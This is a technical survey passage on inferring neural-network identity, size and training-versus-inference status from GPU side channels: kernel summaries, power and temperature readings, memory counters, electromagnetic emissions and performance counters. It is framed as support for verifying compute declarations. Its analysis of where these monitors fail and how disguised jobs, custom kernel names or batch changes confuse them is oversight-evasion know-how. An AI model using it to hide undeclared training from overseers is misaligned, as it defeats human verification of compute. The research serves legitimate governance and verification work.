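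The same two classifiers also identified every network after Anwar and colleagues had pruned it by setting the least important half of its weights to zero. Weiss and colleagues explain that PyTorch doesn't skip these weights, so the GPU multiplies matrices of the same size as before. A kernel summary would therefore show the original size of a model pruned this way.

### Other GPUs and frameworks

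Accuracy fell when the training and test profiles came from different environments. Naive Bayes identified the most exact models in all four tests, with these results:

| Training profiles | Test profiles | Exact model | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 8000 | T4 | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| T4 | Quadro RTX 8000 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 58.2% | 80.0% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 64.1% | 78.3% |

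The random forest, which made no mistakes within one environment, identified the exact model only 41 to 52% of the time in these tests. It did better than naive Bayes at identifying the model family in one test, scoring 91.0% when trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow. An observer who chose a classifier by its score within one environment would still have chosen the wrong one for identifying exact models in another.

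Knowing a model's family narrows down its size only roughly. ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters and ResNet-152 about 60 million, so an observer who knows only that a model is a ResNet is still uncertain about its size by a factor of five.

The two GPUs use mostly the same kernels but run them at different speeds. Both are from NVIDIA's Turing generation, and the drop is likely to be larger between generations. According to a reply in the forum thread *Using gcgemm from CuBLAS*, the choice of kernel depends on the matrices, the CUDA version and the GPU's design, and NVIDIA often changes the rules without notice.

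Newer cuBLAS kernels are also named differently. In the thread *What is this kernel 'nvjet_tst_112x64_64x9_1x2_h_bz_bias_TNN'?*, a user complains that the GPU generation is hard to recognize from such a name. The name still seems to contain a tile size, 112 × 64.

PyTorch and TensorFlow use largely different kernels even on the same GPU. When Anwar and colleagues trained the classifiers on profiles from both frameworks, the random forest and naive Bayes returned to 100% accuracy. The remedy is therefore to profile every candidate model in every environment a customer might use.

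A cloud operator could do much of this. It has the same GPUs as its customers, and recording one profile took Anwar and colleagues between 45 seconds and two minutes. If each of 90 models needed profiles for four software versions, three number formats and ten batch sizes, the operator would have to record 10,800 profiles, which would take a single GPU seven and a half days at one minute each. Models that fill several GPUs would take longer to load and run, and the operator would have to repeat the work as software changed.

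The operator would also need a different profiler. According to NVIDIA's list of changes, nvprof does not work on the A100 or later data-center GPUs, and the *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* release notes list it as removed. Its successor, Nsight Systems, can produce a "CUDA GPU Kernel Summary", so the method should still work.

The release notes also describe an experimental option that makes cuBLAS time several algorithms during a run and keep the fastest. If two algorithms were almost equally fast, identical jobs might use different kernels, so repeated runs would match less closely.

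### Custom and very large transformers

InferNet scored perfectly at recognizing known models. Every candidate was public, and the test profiles came from models that the classifier was trained on, so the score doesn't show that InferNet can measure a new model.

The evidence for language models is also limited. The central comparison includes only four language models, two versions each of RoBERTa and XLM-R, and all have fewer than a billion parameters. Anwar and colleagues give no separate results for the six TensorFlow language models, which include GPT-2 and Gemma. They profiled only inference, so identifying a training job would require separate reference profiles.

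Large transformers probably differ less in their kernel names than image networks do. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that five kernels account for over 90% of the time that language models spend reading a prompt and over 85% of the time they spend generating text. The mix of kernel types is similar in both phases. An observer would have to rely mainly on call counts and run times to tell such models apart.

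Run times depend on how many tokens the model processes at once, and kernel names can too. InferNet's tests kept this number constant by running one input at a time. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) describes a forecasting model with 2.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, for which cuBLAS switched from 128 × 64 to 128 × 128 tiles in every layer when the input was longer. Two of InferNet's three best measurements are the total and average time of a kernel with 128 × 64 tiles, so a switch like this could make one model look like another. A busy inference service handles batches of many sizes, so its summary would mix several kernels for the same layer.

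In a mixture-of-experts model, the call count may not reveal the number of experts. *RaMP* (2026), which presents a method for choosing kernel settings, describes kernels that compute all the experts on a GPU in one launch. The best tile size again depends on the batch. In the eight models studied, for batches of 512 tokens or more, the tile sizes that were fastest for fewer than 32 tokens were 1.7 to 6.1 times slower than the best ones.

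An operator could still infer the depth of a custom transformer from a summary. The operator would not know how many inferences the summary covered, but some kernels, such as the one that looks up the vectors for the input tokens, may run only once per pass. In the RoBERTa example, such a kernel would have 10 calls. The matrix kernel with 128 × 128 tiles has 240 calls, or 24 per pass, which would indicate 24 layers if each layer calls it once. This works only if the operator can tell which kernel does what. A customer who writes its own kernels can give them any names, and fusion changes how many kernels each layer runs.

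The width would be less certain. The prediction tool in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* has an average error of 13.9% when it estimates the run time of fully connected layers with known dimensions. Run time for large matrices is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the square of the width. If an observer knew the number of tokens, a 14% error in time would mean an error of about 7% in the width and 14% in the parameter count. An operator could reduce this error by timing many matrix sizes on its own GPUs. An observer who didn't know the number of tokens could not use run time alone to distinguish a model of width 4,096 processing 1,000 tokens from a model of width 2,048 processing 4,000 tokens, because both would take about the same time.

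A record that includes the dimensions removes this ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues also wrote a program that reads traces from PyTorch's own profiler, which records the settings of each layer. The program generated working code for all 36 image networks without a list of candidate models. But to get such a trace, the attacker had to replace the victim's PyTorch library with a modified version. A cloud operator that did not modify its customers' software would not have these traces.

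## Identifying a model from power, temperature and usage readings

Device counters are much easier to collect than a kernel summary, and ordinary GPU users can often read them. Anwar and colleagues' best classifier reached only 61.3% accuracy with these counters, but their profiles included just a few statistics for each counter. Other researchers have kept the series of readings over a minute or more and identified models or model families with roughly 85 to 99% accuracy.

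Device counters are too slow to capture single layers. At seven readings per second, 143 milliseconds pass between readings. In that time, the T4 in Anwar and colleagues' example would finish two and a half inferences of RoBERTa and launch about 800 kernels. Any difference between models therefore has to appear in the overall level of the readings or in slow changes across them.

### A staircase in the power trace

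In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used nvidia-smi to record a GPU's power and temperature while it ran transformers, without needing administrator rights. They began with a small translation model of their own on a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop graphics card. The model had the original transformer design, in which an encoder processes the whole source sentence at once and a decoder generates the translation one word at a time. The encoder and decoder each had one layer with eight attention heads and a width of 512.

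During a single translation, power rose in steps. It reached 6 W while the encoder ran and climbed to 20 W as the decoder added words. A convolutional network on the same card drew a steady 27.5 W. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the encoder processes a fixed-length input once, while the decoder works on a sequence that grows with every word, so each word takes more computation than the last. When they tested models with three, five and eight layers in each half, power rose in more steps and reached as high as 30 W.

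The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If each step is a word, the number of steps should depend on the length of the translation, not on the number of layers. Perhaps a deeper model takes longer to produce each word, so a slow sensor records more of the rise. The staircase should also depend on the software. A program with a KV cache doesn't recompute earlier words, so the computation for each new word grows much more slowly and the steps may be faint.

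In a busy service, the pattern of requests can dominate the power trace. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of how to simulate the power use of inference, includes a power recording from an H100 serving Llama-3.1-8B. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level while the model generated text and dropped when the request ended. The same model would therefore produce a different trace at a busier hour.

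### Results on a data-center GPU

Chaudhuri and colleagues ran their main tests on an NVIDIA A40. They let the GPU cool to 28 °C, ran one model repeatedly for 120 seconds, and recorded about 840 readings each of power and temperature. Different models drew visibly different amounts of power, and larger ones warmed the GPU faster. The recorded temperature rose in steps, but nvidia-smi shows whole degrees, so a smooth rise would also appear as steps.

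They tested three groups of models. Nine were custom language models with 6 to 48 layers in each half and 8 to 32 attention heads. Eight were pretrained language models from Hugging Face, mostly for translation, and eight were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. They recorded 100 traces per model, trained a small convolutional network on 80 and tested it on the other 20. For the pretrained models, one classifier predicted the family and another predicted the specific model within it.

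The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that always chose the most common answer:

| Task | Possible models | Average accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of a custom model | 9 models with four different head counts | 100% | 44% |
| Layers of a custom model with 16 heads | 4 | 96.25% | 25% |
| Family of a pretrained language model | 8 models in four families | 89% | 50% |
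| Heads of a T5 model | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Layers of a Meta language model | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Family of a vision model | 8 models in four families | 84.75% | 37.5% |
| Heads of a vision model, family known | 2 or 3 | 100% | 33 to 50% |

In the best of five test rounds, accuracy at identifying the model family reached 95% for language models and 91.25% for vision models. Half of the language models belong to T5, so comparing the language result with a one-in-four guess makes it look more impressive than it is. The abstract by Chaudhuri and colleagues reports 100% accuracy for layers and heads, but that figure excludes the custom models with 16 heads, for which the classifier got about three of 80 traces wrong.

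Both classifiers must be right to identify the exact model, so the family classifier limits overall accuracy to about 89% for language models and 85% for vision models. Power level and speed of warming were probably enough to identify the vision models, which have no decoder and so don't produce the decoder's staircase.

Running other programs on the GPU reduced accuracy only a little. With a matrix multiplication running beside the model, average accuracy was 89.25% for the language family, 92% for the layers of the Meta models and 87% for the heads of the T5 models. Adding more programs lowered it only slightly. Kim and colleagues' timing attack was much more sensitive to background programs. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not say whether their classifier was trained on traces with background programs, which would make the test easier.

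The attacker in *Energon* is another customer in a separate MIG partition of the same GPU. The A40 does not support MIG, but *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found, as Fu and colleagues had, that a program in one partition of an A100 could read the power draw of the whole board. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should turn these readings off for sensitive uses, including MIG.

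### Choosing among known configurations

Every model in the test data was also in the training data, so Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test whether power readings can be used to infer the number of heads or layers in an unseen model. When the classifier outputs "32 heads" for a T5 model, it has identified t5-3b, the only T5 model on the list with 32 heads. Replacing that label with "3 billion parameters" would give the same accuracy. The layer count for Meta's models likewise comes from distinguishing two models, one with 600 million parameters and 12 layers in each half, the other with 1.3 billion and 24.

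The number of heads also probably doesn't affect power much by itself, because splitting the same width into more heads leaves the parameter count and most of the arithmetic unchanged. But in seven of the eight language models, the width is 64 times the number of heads, so a model with more heads is also wider and does more work per token. The classifier may well have detected the extra work. A researcher could test this by taking readings from models with the same depth and width but different numbers of heads. A similar test for depth would be to train on models with 12 and 48 layers and then estimate the depth of a model with 24.

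Even the correct numbers of layers and heads do not determine a model's parameter count. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained substitutes for a MarianMT translation model with the correct numbers of both, but treated the inner width of the feed-forward step as unknown and tried 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The substitutes' translations were about equally close to the original's at all three widths, with similarity scores between 93.1 and 93.5. An attacker who wants a working copy can therefore ignore this width, but it greatly affects an estimate of the model's size. At a model width of 512, the three settings give between 0.5 million and 2.1 million feed-forward parameters per layer.

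The experiment also differs from ordinary service because the GPU cools between recordings. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a real attacker could skip the cooling, because a service runs the same model continuously. But a GPU in continuous use is already warm, so it would not show the two-minute climb from 28 °C that the classifier learned. The attacker would have to record the known models on a warm GPU too, and temperature would probably help less.

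### Memory and processor use on small devices

In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022), Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues trained a random forest to identify a model's family from memory and load readings, and tested it on models that were absent from the training data. They used NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. An ordinary user can run NVIDIA's tool tegrastats on these boards to read the total memory in use and the load on the CPU and GPU, at an interval set in milliseconds. They recorded these readings while the board ran image networks from eight families, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

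The random forest was right 99% of the time for the 12 networks in its training data and 87.2% for eight variants it had not seen. Random guessing among eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. Tests on two other Jetson boards gave similar results. Memory was the most useful reading, partly because the CPU and GPU on these boards share one memory, so the total includes the network's weights.

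Most of the new variants were intermediate sizes of known networks. For example, the training data included ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the new ResNets were ResNet-34 and ResNet-101. Testing on these variants gives better evidence than testing on known models, but the classifier could only output one of its eight families, which would give just a rough idea of a network's size.

The attack became much less accurate when another program was using memory. Patwari and colleagues ran an encryption program in the background, and the attack's accuracy fell from 86.4% when the program processed 10 MB of data to 16.9% when it processed 100 MB. ResNet-18's weights take up about 48 MB at 32 bits, so a background program using 100 MB can easily make one network look like another. An operator who measures memory use on a GPU rented to a single customer would not have this problem, although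 the memory that vLLM and JAX reserve in advance could hide the same signal.

### Training jobs on a supercomputer

The data most like an operator's routine records come from TX-Gaia, an MIT computing cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published monitoring data from 3,430 labeled training jobs on the cluster and invited other researchers to identify the networks being trained. According to MIT, the monitoring system sampled each GPU every 100 milliseconds, and the goal was 95% accuracy.

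The jobs cover ten types of network: VGG, ResNet, Inception and U-Net for images, BERT and DistilBERT for text, and four for graphs, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. Several types come in more than one size or version, making 26 classes in total. Each recording has seven readings: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power.

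Tang and colleagues classified one-minute windows, each containing 540 samples of each reading. Their best method ignored the order of the samples and reduced each window to 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varied and how closely each pair of readings varied together. A random forest using these numbers correctly classified 93.0% of windows from the middle of a job and about 90% of windows from random points. Random guessing among the 26 classes would be right about 4% of the time.

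Windows from the start of a job were harder to identify, and no method got more than about 83% of them right. Tang and colleagues suggest that at this stage programs load and prepare data in much the same way whatever the network.

Variation in GPU utilization and variation in power were among the three most useful measurements in one of their tests. This may partly explain why Anwar and colleagues' system readings, which covered only a short run, did worse.

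Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, improved on this by using the entire job. They divided each recording, whatever its length, into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or standard deviation of each reading in each window. Accuracy rose above 95%, compared with 90% for their best result from an unbroken stretch of samples. They do not state whether the classifier chose among the ten types or the 26 classes.

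Accuracy on new jobs would probably be lower. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU recordings, because many jobs used several GPUs. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues put about four fifths of the recordings in the training data and the rest in the test data, and they do not mention keeping recordings from one job together. GPUs that train one network together do nearly the same work at the same time. If the split was random, then for each test recording from a two-GPU job, there was about an 80% chance that the other GPU's recording was in the training data. Tang and colleagues' split has the same weakness. The researchers also ran the labeled jobs themselves, using known implementations of common networks, while a cloud operator's customers write and modify their own.

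The V100 and most of these networks are now old. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) used the TX-Gaia recordings to forecast the cluster's electricity demand, not to identify models. A newer dataset, *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), contains power recordings of language models running on the L40S, A100, H100 and H200, at about ten readings per second. Its fine-tuning runs vary how the GPUs divide the work and how many micro-batches they process per update. Researchers could use these runs to check whether a classifier still recognizes a model after the customer changes such settings.

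A classifier can label a job "unknown" when it fits no known class. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024) describes such a classifier for the Summit supercomputer. It used the power profiles of more than 60,000 jobs and recognized unknown jobs with over 85% accuracy. Its classes are groups of jobs with similar power use, not network architectures, but an operator could apply the same approach to a list of known models.

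### Sensors outside the chip

With faster sensors, an observer can reconstruct networks that aren't on a list of candidates. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times per second, which would give about eleven readings during an average call of RoBERTa's main kernel. The signal dropped sharply between operations, and they recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna to pick up a GPU's radio emissions from up to 6 meters away, and also tested the antenna through a wall. On 260 architectures absent from the training data, they matched 97.6% of the signal to the right type of layer and correctly inferred 94.0% of the layers' settings. They tested five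 consumer graphics cards, but in a data center the emissions of many neighboring GPUs would overlap. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected emissions from a language model 1 meter away through glass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to distinguish training from inference and other work.

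Maia and colleagues also found that a larger batch strengthened their signal only until all of the GPU's cores were busy. Beyond that point, it just made the run longer. The same limit should apply to the power readings in nvidia-smi, so two large language models that both keep a GPU fully occupied may draw similar power even if one is twice the size of the other.

An operator could multiply power by time to get the energy a job used. But energy, like run time, depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters, so to estimate the number of parameters, the operator would also need to know how many tokens the model processed and how efficiently the GPU ran.

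## Telling training from inference with device counters

A GPU with 64 GB in use can hold at most 32 billion parameters in 16-bit inference, but only 4 billion in ordinary training with Adam. Knowing whether the GPU is training or running inference therefore removes a factor of eight from the uncertainty in a size estimate based on memory use. Device counters are often enough to tell the two apart.

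### The extra work of training

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to work out how the error depends on the layer's weights and one to work out how it depends on the layer's input. Training therefore takes six operations per parameter for each token instead of two. For the 6.4-billion-parameter example, that is about 38 billion operations per token, compared with 13 billion for inference.

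Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes energy a basic constraint, because no job can update a model's parameters without the extra work. But total energy alone isn't enough to tell training from inference, because training on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as inference on three million, and the counters don't show how many tokens were processed.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't separate training from inference either. Rahman and Tajdari calculated operations per byte moved for 286 non-training configurations on an H100. About 35% fell within the range for training, and language models reading a prompt in 32-bit precision matched that range almost exactly.

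Changes over time are more informative. A training job repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, while the load on an inference service varies with user requests. One reading per second is too infrequent to show the phases of a short cycle, but it can show how steady the load is and how memory use changes after the workload starts.

### Nine counters, once a second

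Rahman and Tajdari recorded their nine counters during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 covered idle GPUs and other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest inference runs used DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For 49 workloads on a desktop machine, they also compared the GPU's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. In ordinary jobs, each extra watt the GPU reported came with 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the GPU's readings tracked real changes in power well.

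They divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers. Most are simple statistics for one counter, such as its average or spread. Others describe how the job develops:

- **Energy:** the power readings added up over time.
- **Power and memory:** how closely power and memory use rise and fall together.
- **Memory plateau:** how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, and how long it takes to level off.
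- **Repetition:** how much the readings resemble those from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, and whether power follows a regular cycle.
- **Pauses:** how often the GPU is idle and how often it switches between idle and busy, which helps identify inference.

A random forest used these numbers to classify each window as training or not, and was right for 98.2% of windows. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Unlike in the TX-Gaia studies, no run contributed windows to both the training data and the test data. Accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows, which have only about five readings per counter. Accuracy falls when a customer disguises its work.

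For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-step version of the classifier. The first step uses all 166 numbers to decide whether the job is machine learning at all. The second separates training from inference, and it ignores the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed so that it doesn't just learn the levels typical of certain models and GPUs. The classifier does not estimate a model's size, but an operator could still combine its result with the raw memory reading to do so. However, the operator could not tell from a training label alone that a job uses LoRA, for which 16 bytes per parameter is far too many. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include 42 LoRA jobs.

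Rahman and Tajdari call the counters privacy-preserving because they don't expose weights, training data or program settings, although Chaudhuri and colleagues used two of the same readings to identify models.

### New GPUs and new programs

An operator may not need to train the classifier on every type of GPU it owns. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and at least 99.4% for the B200. These scores are higher than the 98.2% for the full collection, perhaps because the tests left out disguised jobs.

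Data from a single GPU model was less useful. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another, but when it was trained on a consumer card, it often labeled fewer than half of the data-center windows correctly.

In these tests the GPU was new to the classifier, but most of the programs probably were not, because the researchers had run many of the same ones on other GPUs. A cloud operator's customers bring their own programs, so another of Rahman and Tajdari's tests is more relevant. They left out one ordinary workload at a time, and the classifier averaged 97.6% on the missing workloads. However, their collection has no jobs on more than eight GPUs and no inference services with many simultaneous users, which are likely to be common in a commercial cloud.

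*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* provides some further evidence that different language models share a pattern in training. The study built a reference from power readings of Llama models training on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another model family, were close to this reference, while inference and the training of an image network were further away. BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. A pattern that many models share helps an operator recognize training, but it can't distinguish those models by size.

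### How many alarms are right

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.1% can still produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 windows, of which 5% are training. The classifier flags about 495 of the 500 training windows and about 291 of the other 9,500, so 63% of its 786 alarms are correct.

The general formula, with b for the share of windows that are training, is

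share of alarms that are correct = 0.989 × b ÷ (0.989 × b + 0.0306 × (1 − b)).

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 25% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct. For that figure to hold, a little over half of their windows must have come from training. The percentage would be lower for an operator that mostly hosts inference.

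These errors can also make size estimates wrong. If the classifier flags the GPU with 64 GB in use as training, the operator would conclude that the model has at most 4 billion parameters. In the 5% example, the alarm has a 37% chance of being false. If it is false, the job could be inference with a model of up to 32 billion parameters, or it might not involve a neural network at all.

An operator can reduce false alarms by judging whole jobs instead of single windows. A day has 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a GPU that never trains a model would cause about 88 false alarms a day. If errors were independent, requiring three flagged windows in a row would cut the false-positive rate to about 0.003% and still catch 97% of training. But an inference job that resembles training in one window probably resembles it in the next, so the benefit would be smaller. The operator can also require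 a higher probability of training before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real training.

### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in the power cables of an H200 with a clamp-on probe, a method that does not depend on the GPU's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at 10 million readings per second. The recordings cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 other workloads. A random forest sorted recordings of models absent from its training data into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

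The optimizer's parameter update, which inference doesn't have, was the clearest sign of training. The signal drops briefly during the update, probably because the GPU spends most of that time moving data to and from memory instead of calculating. Accuracy was still about 95% when the probe ran below full speed, at 38,000 readings per second. But every training recording contained at least one complete update. A job that updates its parameters less than once every five seconds would leave some recordings without this sign.

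Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings show models processing prompts, not generating text. Processing a prompt resembles the forward pass of training, which makes it harder to tell apart from training, but it is only part of what an inference service does.

A later experiment indicates that the 97% may not carry over to other jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings of a much smaller, 168-million-parameter model on the same type of GPU. One version mistook 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows for training, and the other mistook all of them. Differences in sampling and filtering may have contributed.

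Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of training. The observer records a customer's declared work, then flags anything that doesn't resemble it. This method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and 0.6% of windows in which the model generated text as declared. An alarm required three unusual windows out of five consecutive ones. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The reference recordings must cover several days. In a smaller test with a reference from a single day, the method flagged 29% of the same text-generation job on other days. An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training.

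Neither study tried to estimate model size, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier does not use the strength of the signal. But the duration of the optimizer's update might indicate model size. The update processes each trained parameter once, however many tokens the model has just processed, so its duration should grow with the number of parameters on the GPU.

In a mixed-precision Adam update, the GPU reads a 2-byte gradient and 12 bytes of 32-bit values for each parameter, then writes 12 bytes of new values and a 2-byte weight. At 28 bytes per parameter, updating 8 billion parameters moves 224 GB. This would take about 47 milliseconds at the H200's peak memory speed of 4.8 TB per second. An observer would have to know the optimizer, the number formats and the sharding to calculate the parameter count from the update time. Counters read once a second are far too slow to measure that time.

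### The power meter of a whole facility

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what a meter on the power supply of an entire data center could detect. In a large training run, many GPUs alternate together between computing and exchanging gradients, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. Inference requests start and finish at different times and normally produce no such rhythm. The paper's method searches five-minute power recordings for a rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

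In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided the meter took at least two readings per second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%, so a log fast enough for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be too slow for this method. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and had not checked it against real recordings. They also warn that some ordinary inference, such as a large batch job that repeats the same pass, could look like training.

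A model's size can't be inferred from the speed of the rhythm alone, because the speed also depends on the batch size, the type of GPU, the network between the GPUs and the way they divide the work. Doubling the number of parameters and halving the number of tokens per update leaves the amount of arithmetic per update about the same, so two models of different sizes could produce the same rhythm.

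Total energy roughly indicates how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on A100 GPUs, depending mainly on the number format. Even among 16-bit multiplications, the energy ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. An observer who knew the format could therefore still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two. In the worst case, an observer with only a power meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format.

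Even an exact count of operations would leave the number of tokens unknown. Training a model with 6.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes as many operations as training one with 64 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

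## Checking a declared model size with performance counters

Performance counters can help an observer separate a model's size from the number of tokens it processes. They record how many bytes each kernel loaded as well as how many operations it performed, and a layer's weights take up the same number of bytes however many tokens pass through it. Xu, Gong and colleagues built an oversight tool called Wave on performance counters and presented it at ASPLOS 2026, a computer systems conference. The code is on GitHub under sept-usc, the account of the University of Southern California lab led by Li, one of the developers.

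An inspector using Wave only checks a declaration that a language model has at least, or at most, a certain size. This is a narrower goal than that of Hu and colleagues, who used data volumes to reconstruct unknown networks. The counters don't expose the weights, because an ordinary matrix multiplication loads the same number of bytes whatever their values. SIGARCH's blog *Computer Architecture Today* notes that side channels have revealed architectures, but none can recover the weights of a large language model at scale.

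### Bytes and operations in one layer

The check uses performance counters recorded while a model generates a token. imec's *What is your GPU* explains how this differs from reading a prompt. A model reads a prompt by multiplying large matrices, so it uses each weight it loads for many tokens. During generation, it processes only one new token per sequence and hardly reuses the weights. For Wave's minimum-size test, sept-usc had each model produce two tokens. The first came from reading the prompt, and the check used the counters recorded during the second.

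Using the second token has two advantages. The input matrix has one row per sequence, so its height is the batch size and the inspector doesn't need to know the length of the prompt. The kernel also has little need to load a weight twice. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens and tiles 128 rows high, the output has 16 rows of tiles, and each row needs the entire weight matrix. The thread blocks would request every weight 16 times, and the caches would determine how many of those requests reached main memory. With four sequences and one token each, a single row of tiles covers the output.

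Take the query, key and value step of the standard transformer, with hidden size h and a batch of B sequences. Each of its 3h² parameters takes two operations per sequence. At 16 bits, the parameters and the B × h input numbers take up 2 bytes each. For one layer,

operations = 6 × B × h²

bytes loaded = 6 × h² + 2 × B × h.

If h = 4,096, one of the three weight matrices has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters and takes up 33,554,432 bytes, or about 33.6 MB. All three take 100.7 MB. The input adds only 8 KB per sequence, so nearly all the bytes loaded are weights. A model with L layers repeats the step L times, which gives these relationships for one generation step:

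| Change | Operations | Bytes loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the hidden size | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Twice as many layers | Twice as many | Twice as many |
| Twice the batch size | Twice as many | Almost unchanged |

The repository illustrates the first two relationships with operation counts from an RTX 5080 for Llama models of different widths and depths. It also compares the bytes loaded in the query, key and value step with the theoretical values.

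An inspector can estimate size without determining depth and width separately. By the 12Lh² rule, the query, key and value matrices hold a quarter of the parameters in the layers. At 16 bits, the parameter count is therefore about twice the number of bytes loaded in this step across all layers. The 32-layer example loads 3.22 GB, which gives 6.44 billion parameters. The equally large model with 64 layers and a hidden size of 2,896 would load the same amount.

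Counting each kernel separately matters because generation also reads the KV cache. *What is your GPU* points out that sequences in a batch can share the weights, but each needs its own cache. In the 32-layer example, the cache for four sequences of 2,048 tokens takes 4.3 GB, and the weights take 12.9 GB. An inspector with only the total for the whole step could mistake the cache for a third more parameters. The kernels that multiply by the weight matrices don't read the cache, so their counters exclude it.

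### Why two counts may not be enough

If the weights have 16 bits, the number of operations divided by the number of bytes loaded gives the batch size. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and four sequences, the kernel performs 134 million operations and loads 33.6 MB, a ratio of four. But multiplying a 4-bit 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by a single sequence produces the same two counts. A 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 has 6.4 billion parameters, while one with a width of 8,192 has 25.8 billion.

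We can distinguish these models by the number of bytes the kernel writes. The first produces 4 × 4,096 output numbers, or 32,768 bytes at 16 bits each, and the second produces 8,192 numbers, or 16,384 bytes. For an h × h matrix and batch size B, dividing operations by bytes written gives 2Bh² ÷ 2Bh = h, so the batch size cancels out and the format of the weights doesn't matter. For the first model, 134 million operations divided by 32,768 bytes gives 4,096.

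In practice, a kernel that works on tiles of 64 rows may do the arithmetic for all 64 even if only four contain data, which would multiply the operation count by 16. The width calculated from operations and bytes written would be 16 times too large, while the weight bytes would stay the same. This is a good reason to collect many counters. Wave uses 24 for each kernel, according to Rahman and Tajdari.

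### From counts to a verdict

An inspector can treat each count as a constraint on the model. If the counter shows 100.7 MB for the query, key and value step, any candidate must have a hidden size h and batch size B for which 6h² + 2Bh is close to that number. The operation count and the number of repeated steps add two more constraints. The last constraint is that the model violates the declaration, so if the declared minimum is 5 billion parameters, the inspector searches for a smaller model that satisfies all the other constraints.

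If the search finds such a model, the declaration fails, because a model that breaks it could have produced the counts. Otherwise it passes.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever made the declaration. Suppose a provider runs the 6.4-billion-parameter model in the example above and declares a maximum of 10 billion. If the inspector has only the operations and the bytes loaded and doesn't know the number format, the 25.8-billion-parameter model also fits, so the honest provider fails the check. Adding the bytes written rules out the larger model, and the provider passes. Too few counters lead to false accusations. Inaccurate constraints can also exclude the true model and let a false declaration pass.

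### Margins of 25%

sept-usc tested the check with declarations set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the model's true size. In the repository, a false positive is a solution where there should be none, and a false negative is a missing solution. The table applies the four cases to the 6.4-billion-parameter example:

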